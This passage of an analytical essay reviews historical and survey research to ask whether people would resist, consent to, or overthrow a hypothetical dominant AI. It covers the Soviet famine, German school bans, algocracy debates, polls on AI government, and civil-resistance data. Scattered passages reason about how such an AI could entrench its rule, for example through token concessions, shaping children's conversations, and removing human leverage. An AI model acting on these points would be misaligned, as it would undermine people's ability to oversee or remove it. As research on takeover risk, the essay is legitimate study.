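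Voters after the war had good reason to be careful, because each ballot had one approved candidate, officials rarely protected its secrecy, and they treated votes against the candidate as disloyalty. The famine's effect on protests peaked in the winter of 1989–90, when the threat of arrest had fallen. The share of protests across the Soviet Union that ended in arrests dropped from 14% in August to 2% in January. The effect weakened late in 1990, as arrests rose again.

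Rozenas and Zhukov also used a September 2017 survey of 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine. In places that pro-Russian separatists had never held, people whose relatives had died in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups than others were, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. In places that the separatists had controlled for 90 days, the difference was −0.08, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Three months of separatist rule seem to have been enough to stop people from expressing an inherited opinion, or at least from sharing it with an interviewer.

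Some of the measures are crude. Rozenas and Zhukov had no direct record of opposition to partisans, so they inferred it from a lack of partisan camps. The protest results depend heavily on the weather method, since a simple comparison of districts finds almost no difference. The reversals are harder to explain by other causes, because a district where people had always disliked Moscow for some unrelated reason would not be expected to become unusually loyal in 1944 and rebellious again in the 1980s.

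Only about 20% of those surveyed reported losing relatives to the famine, but people in the worst-hit districts were more anti-Russian whether or not their own family had suffered. Neighbours and friends probably passed on the memory too, so children could inherit hostility from outside their families. *The Political Legacy of Violence*, an earlier study, examined a region of western Ukraine from which Stalin's security services had deported more than 250,000 people to Siberia. Communities that had suffered more of this violence later opposed the political forces they associated with those responsible.

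### The ban on German in American schools

A ruler can also provoke opposition without killing anyone. Before the First World War, German Americans ran a large network of private schools, and some public schools in cities such as Cincinnati and Indianapolis taught in German for half the day. When the United States entered the war, the language became suspect. The governor of Iowa wanted only English spoken on trains and over the telephone. In 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned German from elementary schools, including private ones.

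Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, tested whether the ban had made German children more American by comparing Ohio and Indiana with neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such law. Children in the two pairs of states might have differed anyway, so Fouka also compared people too old to have been in school in 1919 (a difference-in-differences design). If the gap between the states was larger among the younger group, the ban was the likely cause.

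Fouka started with 30,987 American-born men and boys in the border counties who had German parents, and traced 14,593 of them to the 1930 or 1940 census. Those who had gone to school under the ban gave their children more distinctively German names, a shift comparable to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. They were also six to nine percentage points more likely to marry another German American.

To test loyalty directly, Fouka used army records from the Second World War, when volunteers could end up fighting their parents' country. The gap in volunteering between the two pairs of states was about 2 percentage points among men who had been too old for the ban to affect them, and 9.6 points among the younger men it did affect. Fouka estimates that the ban made men at least seven percentage points less likely to volunteer. This is a very large effect, since only 13% of the younger men volunteered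 on average.

The marriage result is less certain than the others. In the simplest comparison, the ban appeared to make marriage outside the group more common. It appeared to make it less common once Fouka accounted for the number of German Americans available to marry. The records also don't show which children had been taught in German, though that should make the estimates too small. Fouka (2020) published a later version of the study in an economics journal with the same three main findings.

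Parents seem to have caused the backlash. It was stronger where Germans were a small minority, perhaps because parents there could not rely on other children to pass on the culture and so did more themselves. It was also stronger where there were more Lutherans, whose church ran many of the German schools. Among people with only one German parent, the effect was weaker or reversed. The ban therefore pushed apart German Americans with one German parent and those with two, and had no clear effect on assimilation overall.

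Bans on teaching in German did weaken the language in the United States. The Supreme Court struck down these bans for private schools in 1923, but most church schools never went back to teaching in German. German Americans kept or strengthened their German identity but lost one of the main ways of passing it on.

Open hostility had a different effect. In *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* (2019), Fouka found that German immigrants responded to wartime harassment by giving themselves and their children more American names and applying for citizenship in greater numbers, especially in the most hostile states. Timing may explain the difference from the school study. The immigrants were naming children while mobs were attacking Germans, whereas the schoolchildren became parents years later, when a German name was less dangerous. This explanation would match the Ukrainian pattern,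 though Fouka's studies did not test it.

Similar reactions still occur in Denmark, where the government publishes a list of neighbourhoods that it officially labelled "ghettos". Foged, Freitas-Monteiro and Hasager (2025), in *Harsh Rhetoric and Cultural Identity*, found that non-Western residents of listed areas became more likely to give their children foreign-sounding names, identified more strongly as immigrants and sent fewer children to early childcare. Harsh official language was enough to cause these changes, without any ban on the residents' culture.

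Governments sometimes change people's identity through schools. Fouka (2023) lists nineteenth-century France among the successes, and the earlier paper mentions a new Chinese curriculum that measurably changed students' political attitudes. Derks (2024), in *Popular Backlash to Language Assimilation Regimes*, raises the possibility that a backlash could eventually give way to national unity. A dominant AI therefore could not count on schools to make children loyal, but it could avoid some opposition by leaving their language and customs alone.

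### How long an inherited identity lasts in Alsace-Lorraine

After defeating France in 1871, Germany annexed most of Alsace and part of Lorraine. France recovered them in 1918, Germany seized them again in 1940, and France has held them since the end of the Second World War. Both states tried to remake the inhabitants. After 1918 French officials sorted people into four classes by ancestry and replaced German with French in the schools.

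The economists Sirus Dehdari and Kai Gehring studied the effects in *The Origins of Common Identity* (2018; published in a journal in 2022). They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing places on either side of the 1871 border, which had split fairly uniform regions. If neighbouring towns were alike before the annexation, differences that appear at the old border probably come from what happened afterwards.

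Dehdari and Gehring found, using surveys and votes covering more than half a century, that people in the formerly annexed area had a persistently stronger regional identity. The difference was greatest among the first two age cohorts after the Second World War. People there also wanted more decisions made in the region. Regional newspapers and regionalist parties helped to sustain this identity. The area still has some laws of its own, including on religion and health insurance, so institutions may have preserved the difference as much as memories of repression did.

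The weaker result for later cohorts suggests that even an inherited identity fades once the repression that produced it ends. That identity had also become fairly mild. Most people in Alsace do not want to leave France, and a ruler can grant a wish for more regional decisions without giving up much. A dominant AI could face a similar movement without being in danger, particularly if people cared more about running their own towns than about who held power above them.

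### If the ruler does not weaken

Descendants often acted effectively on inherited hostility when the ruler was losing control. Ukrainian districts that had suffered famine became centres of protest when the Soviet police stopped making arrests. The Crimean Tatars had campaigned to go home for decades, but the mass return came only as the Soviet Union was breaking down. If a dominant AI could never lose control in this way, the evidence from Ukraine suggests that the people with the most reason to hate it might be the most obedient for as long as they lived, and so might their grandchildren.

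The four studies probably make inheritance look stronger than it usually is, because researchers can study only peoples who still exist as a group and can express an opinion, and many conquered peoples do not. Julius Caesar conquered Gaul in the 50s BC. A few centuries later its people spoke Latin and thought of themselves as Romans, and their old language was dying out, so a researcher could not have found a separate group of Gauls who still resented Rome.

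The Gauls, however, could join their conquerors. In AD 48 the emperor Claudius opened the Roman Senate to nobles from much of Gaul, and in 212 almost every free person in the empire became a citizen. Spain's rulers similarly let leading families from conquered Granada marry into the Spanish nobility. After a few generations, many people are descended from both sides and have less reason to continue the conflict. An AI could give people offices and honours, but their children would still be human and could not join the ruling group.

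Conquered peoples could outlive their rulers or see a rival empire invade, as Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, so parents had reason to teach their children to wait for such a change. If a dominant AI did not age and had no rivals, some parents might stop teaching this, to spare their children a life of useless anger.

In other ways, conquest may have been worse than AI rule would be. European conquerors brought diseases that killed most of the people in many parts of the Americas, and settlers took the survivors' land. An AI might do neither. Its subjects would then be more numerous and better organised than the survivors of an epidemic, but they would also have less to avenge. If they had no famine or lost homeland to remember, it is unclear what grievance grandparents would pass on, though the loss of self-government might be enough.

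An inherited grudge could also hurt a ruler that needed its subjects as soldiers, a problem that an AI with a robot army would not have. Rozenas and Zhukov studied more than a million Red Army soldiers born in Soviet Ukraine and found some evidence, though statistically weak, that men from the districts that had starved most were more likely to desert, surrender or go missing.

Finally, conquered people could usually talk privately at home. The Soviet state banned discussion of the famine, but its officials could not listen to every conversation, and people kept the memory alive for more than fifty years. An AI that taught children, answered their questions and kept them company would be present at many conversations in which a grandmother might otherwise have told them what happened.

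## Whether people would consent to an AI that governs well

Unlike many conquerors, a dominant AI might treat its subjects well. It might cure diseases, keep the streets safe, pay everyone a good income and settle disputes more fairly than any human court. Some people would think they owed it obedience because it governed well. Others would say that good results cannot give a person or an AI the right to rule.

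### Results, fair procedure and having a say

People may accept a government because it gets good results, because it follows fair procedures or because they have a say in what it does. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called good results "output legitimacy" and having a say "input legitimacy". Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput legitimacy" for the fairness of the process in between, including whether officials act openly and follow their own rules.

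A dominant AI could produce good results. It could also follow fair procedures by treating similar cases alike and explaining its decisions honestly. It could consult people, but their votes could not bind it.

A dominant AI that followed fair procedures might win a good deal of obedience. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people's sense of being treated fairly affects whether they obey the law and see government action as legitimate.

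Philosophers usually use "legitimacy" differently, to mean that a ruler is entitled to be obeyed, whatever the governed believe. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) also separates legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should hold power at all, from fairness, which concerns how it uses that power. A general who seizes power in a coup may govern fairly, but that does not explain why the general should govern.

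### Danaher's argument against algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) argues that government by algorithm can lose legitimacy even while it gets better results. His argument covers systems that have not seized power, such as a tax office where software picks the people to audit and officials can still override its choices. If the argument holds for such an office, it should apply more strongly to an AI that nobody can override.

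Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The case for epistocracy has three premises: some political outcomes are better than others, governments should be judged by whether they achieve the better ones, and some people are better than the rest at working out how. It seems to follow that those people should have most or all of the power. Estlund accepts that experts may know more but rejects the conclusion, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A government that forces people to obey must be able to justify itself with reasons they can understand, and experts may not be able to supply them.

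Danaher extends the debate about rule by experts to algorithms. Governments adopt algorithms because they are faster and more accurate than officials. But he argues that decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in decisions and understand them. As governments rely more on algorithms, people can do less of both, so the government's legitimacy is at risk.

Danaher thinks that both results and procedure matter, and that a government may have to trade one against the other. If only results mattered, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that produced more accurate verdicts, and if only procedure mattered, it could justify a disastrous decision because it had listened to everybody politely.

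Danaher's main concern is opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision. He distinguishes this from the secret collection of personal data, which is a privacy problem. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know that the system saves space and time, but they cannot find anything without its directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could become similarly opaque through steps that each look like a sensible improvement.

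One reply is that people need only know roughly what a system does. A taxpayer, for example, might be content to know that a program looks for likely tax evaders. Danaher thinks this is not enough when the state can force people to comply, because they should be able to examine and question the factors the system uses. Another reply is that engineers could build systems people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles to this: companies and governments keep many systems secret, people often cannot tell why a program that learns from data produced a result, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

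### Resistance and accommodation

One of the two remedies Danaher considers is "resistance", by which he means blocking or dismantling the algorithms. This would be difficult because people use the underlying technology every day, often without noticing what it makes possible. He also doubts that it would be right, because an understaffed tax agency can catch more evaders with software, and the recovered tax pays for public services. Algorithms may be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, though software can reproduce its designers' prejudices.

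"Accommodation" means keeping the algorithms while keeping people involved. The simplest way is to guarantee human review. European data protection law did this for some automated decisions when Danaher wrote, and still does. But a reviewer cannot check reasoning that no human can follow. If only specialists can follow it, ordinary citizens would have to trust them, which would bring back the rule by experts that Estlund objected to.

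Drugs or implants might help people understand the systems better, but modest improvements would make ordinary people only about as clever as today's cleverest, who cannot follow the most complex algorithms either. Citizens could also record the officials who record them, but this would not help them understand the algorithms' calculations.

Danaher next suggests a personal AI assistant that explains the government's algorithms, an idea that sounded more futuristic in 2016 than it does now. But he objects that large organisations own the data and that most people would depend on someone else to build their assistant. He also notes that when chess players teamed up with computers, top players sometimes did worse because they second-guessed the machine too often. If citizens likewise did best by deferring to their assistants, they would be taking advice they didn't understand. Under a dominant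 AI, the assistant might also be part of the system it was explaining.

The last possibility is to merge human minds with the algorithms. Danaher considers this highly speculative. He also doubts that people would remain separate individuals after merging, and the original worry was based on individuals' right to a say.

He thinks the best hope is to combine two of these measures. The law would allow only systems that the most capable humans could review, and enhancement would let everyone else review them too. He is not confident that the enhancements would arrive in time. Such a law would also have to come before an AI became dominant, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

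### Whether opacity is the real problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, by violating the public's rights or the obligations that rulers owe them. For example, a welfare office that refuses to explain its decisions may be hiding favouritism, and claimants cannot appeal against reasons they have never seen. On this account, the secrecy is wrong because of the favouritism and the lost chance to appeal.

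Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be under these obligations in the way human rulers are, so the usual standards of legitimacy would apply to them less strongly. Volkov concludes only that opponents of algocracy need a better argument, not that algocracy is legitimate.

A government that hands a decision to an algorithm still has its own obligations. A dominant AI would have no government above it. If it could understand and keep promises, people might reasonably say that it owed them explanations. If it could not have obligations, people would be living under a power that could not wrong them whatever it did, which seems to be a reason to reject its rule.

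Volkov's reply also fails to answer Estlund's challenge. An AI could explain every decision perfectly and violate nobody's other rights, but still have no answer when people asked who had put it in charge.

### Surveys about replacing politicians

Many people tell pollsters that they would let AI take over some political decisions. IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in January 2019 (World Economic Forum, 2019). It found that 25% "somewhat or totally" favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The university announced the result under the headline *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*.

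In 2021 IE University reported a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, in which 51% of Europeans and 31% of Britons said they would give parliamentary seats to algorithms. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) puts opposition at 69% in the United Kingdom, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports higher support among younger adults, with over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 in favour. The Conversation's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2025) adds that Chinese respondents were more enthusiastic than Europeans, while Americans were more cautious.

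The questions were different, so support did not necessarily double in two years. The 2021 question combined giving seats to an algorithm with reducing the number of national politicians, so people who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. The British figures for and against add up to 100%, so they include no one who was unsure, even though few people can have thought much about the idea before.

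In the same survey, only a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant to decide their welfare payments or approve a work visa. They were apparently more willing to replace members of parliament than the officials who might handle their own case. Dislike of politicians explains this better than a general faith in algorithms. Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the centre that ran the survey, also linked the result to a long decline of belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

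Support may also depend on which politicians are in office. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel hypothesise that people in highly polarised countries prefer their own party to an AI but become more favourable to the AI when the other party is in power. If so, some of the AI's supporters would stop supporting it once their own party won an election.

More recent results suggest much less enthusiasm. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 adults in ten countries to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss. Overall, 90.3% chose the human, and at least 84% did so in every country. The survey did not repeat the question about parliament, but the preference for a human boss was consistent across age groups, so younger adults' enthusiasm in 2021 may not extend to taking orders from an AI.

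The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that collects public opinion on AI, has asked more directly whether better decisions would be enough for people to consent to AI rule. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them. This means that about nine in ten or more of the people who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives did not choose to have it decide for them.

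Few wanted a human representative to decide for them either (8.4%), while 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. A large country cannot put every decision to all its citizens, though this may work in a village. Some of these people might prefer an AI if the only alternative were their current government.

In an earlier round with 1,052 participants, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. Trust in chatbots is a poor guide to whether people would consent to an AI that governs, because people can ignore a chatbot's advice and a chatbot does not tax them.

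A sizeable minority in these surveys might still accept AI rule for its results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants in 2025 thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. However, the participants were not typical of the world's population. All needed a reliable internet connection, and two thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35.

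Richer people may be easier to persuade. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 survey covering 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. This may be because executives expect to give such systems instructions, while workers expect to take instructions from them.

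*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists AI candidates or representatives in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan, and finds that they attracted more media attention than votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, the "AI Mayor" lost support over successive elections and received only 516 votes in 2022. The same work cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Voters may have rejected the AI candidates because the campaigns were obscure novelties or because the systems were much weaker than today's, so the election losses do not refute the study's result.

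### Experiments on who decides

Experiments can separate opinions of AI from opinions of politicians a little better, because researchers can change only who makes a decision. Starke and Lünich (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people about the European Union's budget. Depending on the version, politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or politicians chose among options that an AI system had suggested.

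Participants thought citizens had the most influence under the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone. They rated the procedure and results about as good when AI helped politicians as when politicians decided alone, but they tended to see an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. This suggests that people object more to losing human decision-makers than to involving AI.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond to learning about the benefits and drawbacks of AI in government. Their 1,198 British participants each read descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions, people did the work, as they do now. In others, AI took over routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The remaining versions described the same benefits but added a drawback: the government would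 come to depend on AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or they could not see how it reached them.

A description of the benefits alone raised participants' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. The trust measure partly covered whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so it is close to a judgement of results. But the same description increased participants' feeling that they were losing control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale.

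When the description mentioned irreversible dependence, participants' feeling of lost control rose to 5.43, and trust fell below that in the version without AI. The other two drawbacks had almost the same effect. With any of the three, roughly two thirds of participants or more wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early benefits encourage governments to use more AI, and wider use then makes the drawbacks more obvious.

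The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI, because no version warned participants about corrupt or prejudiced officials. It also measured participants' reactions only a few minutes after they read a warning. People who had lived comfortably with such a system for ten years might care less.

The result is relevant to the dispute between Danaher and Volkov because opacity bothered people about as much as being unable to challenge a decision. But the description of opacity also brought up privacy, which Danaher treats as a separate problem, and people's reactions cannot establish what a ruler is entitled to do.

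People may also choose an AI and then dislike what it decides. In an online experiment, Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024) let participants choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute money. More than 60% chose the algorithm, yet participants rated the human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mostly on what they gained and what they thought was fair. An AI that came to power with majority support could therefore lose some of that support once its decisions disappointed people.

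Political scientists call people's willingness to accept decisions that go against them "losers' consent". Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to increase it. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of a policy issue, and a display showed these alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment, 181 people saw decisions go against their preferences. Those who used the display thought the process more legitimate and trusted it more. A dominant AI could use the same method to help people understand each other, or to make them content with decisions they could not change.

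### When people trust algorithms

Older research found that people sometimes distrust algorithms and sometimes trust them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

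These findings can both be true. Logg's participants were judging advice they could ignore, and they had not first seen the algorithm fail. In another study, published in 2018, Dietvorst's team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

That result could be misleading for a ruler. A government might win people's trust by letting them make small changes while giving them no power over anything important. A dominant AI could do the same by letting towns choose their own school holidays and street names.

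### Consent that cannot be withdrawn

Almost all of this evidence concerns consent that people could take back. A survey respondent who would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm probably assumes that people could vote it out, or at least switch it off, if it governed badly. People are more willing to try a new government when they know they can get rid of it.

Elections also give losers a reason to accept defeat, because they may win next time. A dominant AI could treat its opponents well and listen to them patiently, but they would have no chance of replacing it. People who disagreed with it about something fundamental, such as abortion or the treatment of animals, would have to hope that it changed its mind.

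A population might knowingly vote to give up this chance. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because the agreement would destroy the freedom that justified letting him make it. The comparison is imperfect because life under a good AI might be nothing like slavery. But a permanent transfer of power would also bind everyone who voted against it and everyone born later.

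In 1748, David Hume rejected the argument that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared a poor man who stays to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Later generations under a worldwide AI might seem to consent by living under it and accepting its benefits, but they would have even less choice. If they said they were content, they might mean it, or they might have stopped wanting what they could not have, as people partly did in experiments where a restriction was certain to take effect.

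People could also gradually lose the power to withdraw consent, without ever voting to give it up. The British participants reacted strongly to a warning about irreversible dependence on AI, but people may get no such warning in ordinary life. A government could check whether it can still manage alone by running its services without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

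## Whether popular resistance to a dominant AI could succeed

People who no longer consented to a dominant AI could not, by definition, overrule it while it remained dominant. They would need some way to end its dominance or to win concessions from it. People could also try to stop an AI before it became dominant. In each case, their chances would depend mostly on how much leverage they had.

### Why rulers need their subjects

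The best-known theory of how unarmed people defeat governments comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp. He argued that a dictator is no stronger than anyone else, so the power to rule must come from other people. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of that power: authority, the number of people who obey and help, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources such as money and transport, and the ability to punish.

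All six depend on cooperation. A ruler needs police officers, jailers and soldiers to punish people who disobey, and they can also refuse. If enough people refuse for long enough, the former rulers "become simply ordinary people".

Refusal works best when people act through organisations such as unions, churches and town councils, because a ruler can deal with isolated opponents one by one. Its success also depends on how much the ruler needs the people who refuse. Sharp describes four ways a campaign can win. The ruler may come to agree with it, make concessions to avoid something worse, lose the ability to resist its demands, or fall apart. Sharp thinks concessions are the most common result and that a change of mind is rare.

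No ruler needs everyone's cooperation. Sandbrook's *10 Essential Things to Know about Nonviolent Resistance* points out that the Nazis could destroy Jews, Roma, disabled people and union leaders as long as most ethnic Germans went along. A group that the ruler does not need gains nothing by refusing to cooperate, and all of humanity would be in that position if a dominant AI needed no human help.

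A dominant AI would not fit Sharp's assumption that a ruler has "no more power than any other human being" (extract published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016). It could run many copies of itself and do the work of clerks, engineers and police at the same time. Even without leverage, people might still persuade it to change its mind, but only if it cared about their reasons.

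### How often popular campaigns succeed

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. Unarmed campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and armed ones 26%.

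They argue that this is because more people will join a campaign that does not ask them to fight, and because a government finds it harder to justify shooting unarmed people. When governments responded with violence, unarmed campaigns were more than six times as likely as armed ones to succeed. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

Stephan and Chenoweth found that security forces defected in about 52% of successful unarmed campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without such defections. This figure covers only soldiers and police, and they note that civilian officials may change sides when the army does not, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. The campaigns that succeeded without military or police defections may therefore offer little encouragement to people facing robot police if an AI has also replaced civilian officials,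 since there would be no soldiers, police or officials left to change sides.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the comparison to 565 campaigns that had begun and ended by 2019. The success rates were almost the same as in the earlier comparison, at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the evidence that unarmed campaigns are more effective than armed ones. They found that some results had been misreported and that others changed when they made small, reasonable adjustments to the statistical models. They conclude that the data do not clearly show that unarmed campaigns are substantially more effective, though they do not claim that peaceful methods backfire.

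The success rates for both kinds of campaign are probably too high, because researchers rarely hear of movements that a government crushes at the start. An AI that watched everyone might crush most movements that early. More importantly, every government in the data was human and needed human helpers, which gave people some leverage, so the figures cannot be used to estimate the odds against a ruler that needs nobody.

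### The 3.5% rule and the fall in success rates

Activists often cite a rule that no government can withstand a campaign if 3.5% of the population takes part at its peak. That is nearly 12 million people in the United States and about 290 million worldwide. Chenoweth, who first publicised the figure, calls it a tendency rather than a law in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024). Most successful movements never reached 3.5%, and an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) adds Brunei as a second exception.

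The rule may also partly reverse cause and effect. People are more willing to join a protest that looks likely to win, so a very large crowd can be a sign that a government is already failing.

Unarmed campaigns have become less successful. Their success rate reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. Only 8% of armed campaigns have succeeded since 2010. In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline in unarmed campaigns' success mainly to changes in the movements. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and organisers relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes.

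By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on the decline in defections, especially by security forces. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on crowds in Belgrade who were demanding that President Slobodan Milošević leave office. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such feelings, dismissed officers whose loyalty they doubted and borrowed troops from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Automated police would complete this trend, because robots have no friends or relatives among the protesters.

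AI might help the protesters too. Chenoweth's team at Harvard has studied whether AI tools could help movements plan and identify which of a government's supporters might desert it. If the ruler were a dominant AI, however, it might be running those tools.

### How AI could end the state's need for people

The argument that AI will remove people's leverage does not depend on an AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that states serve their citizens largely because states need them. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

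They expect that if AI systems do most of the work, governments will raise most of their money by taxing AI profits, and will have less to lose if people are unhealthy, badly educated or unwilling to work.

Security forces currently limit a government in two ways. If the government harms the families its soldiers come from, the army may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it began.

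Officials also use their own judgement when they apply the law, and citizens can use the law against the state. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, the laws might become so complicated that nobody could challenge a decision without an AI's help.

Rivalry between countries would push governments in this direction even if their leaders had doubts. Elections could continue, and people might enjoy less crime and better services, but governments would face weaker consequences for ignoring voters.

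Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, and its monarchy survived.

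The kings of Jordan and Morocco also survived, and they have very little oil, so oil cannot be the whole explanation. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed many countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway's example suggests that people would do best to secure strong institutions before AI provides most of the state's income.

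Iran shows another limit to the comparison. The Shah had little need for most Iranians' taxes, but he needed the oil workers, whose strikes in late 1978 cut production by more than half and helped bring him down. These workers had a great deal of economic leverage over him even though most Iranians had lost theirs.

### The argument that the window for revolt is closing

Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, reduces the conditions for popular power to a formula:

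power = (violence or work) and coordination.

A group has a say in politics if its members can act together and are able either to fight or to withhold work that the state needs. Medieval peasants grew the food but were scattered and mostly illiterate, so they could rarely use their leverage. Workers in industrial countries can usually organize and withhold work that matters. People in a world run by AI might talk to each other constantly but have nothing important to withhold.

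This could happen without mass unemployment. Borretti imagines people moving into work that customers want a human to do, such as teaching fitness classes or making podcasts. They might be well paid and enjoy the work, but a strike by podcasters would not put pressure on any government.

One objection is that rich countries have moved from factory work to services without becoming dictatorships. Borretti answers that a small number of workers can protect everyone else. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in the rest of the economy can still paralyse the country. Borretti admits that this answer is hard to test because, if it is right, democracy could look healthy until AI had taken over nearly all physical work.

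Armed revolt would become harder for similar reasons. Crowds have sometimes overwhelmed soldiers because the crowds were larger and because soldiers who expected to lose changed sides. An AI could replace its losses quickly, and its machines would not desert to save themselves.

If this is right, people cannot safely wait to see how AI treats them. A government might promise everyone an income while it still feared unrest, then stop paying once it no longer did. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote because nobody would have trusted a promise to share wealth. But an election result takes effect only if officials and soldiers carry it out. If AI did their jobs, the right to vote might be no more reliable than a promise.

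Borretti thinks that if this doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that institutions change slowly and powerful people benefit from keeping them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to offend them. But pensioners have votes that others will enforce and children who work, so they are safer than a whole population without leverage would be.

### Work that AI still needs people to do

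One reply is that AI depends on physical work, much of which people still do. They mine the metals, build the factories, transport the parts and keep the power stations running. An AI that needed these workers would have to keep them cooperative. Sharp observes that a ruler suffers most from losing people with special skills, so even a small group of skilled workers could matter, as the Iranian oil workers did.

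An AI that still depended on human workers could be dominant only if something stopped them from shutting it down at will. They might be unable to organise, or a shutdown might hurt them more than it hurt the AI. For example, if a strike that cut off the AI's electricity also cut off hospitals and the food system, people might have to give in before the AI did.

The AI could also choose which people it relied on. Oil-rich Gulf states employ millions of foreign workers and can deport those who cause trouble. An AI might similarly pay a few essential workers very well, or keep several groups able to do the same job.

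Workers would have this leverage only until robots could do their jobs. Sahoo (2026) argues that the loss of human capacity can also make recovery infeasible. Workers who stopped an AI would still need people who knew how to run a country without it.

### Countries outside the AI's control

AI may become dominant in some countries long before others. *Stable totalitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a regime would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change to make its rule permanent. The essay says that no totalitarian state has come close, but that advanced AI could make this possible.

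A free country could take in refugees, broadcast uncensored news and show people that another way of life still worked. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, campaigns with open support from a foreign state were more than three times as likely to succeed against a repressive government, though international sanctions made no clear difference. Chenoweth later cautioned that success has depended much more on mass participation and defections than on "fickle foreign governments".

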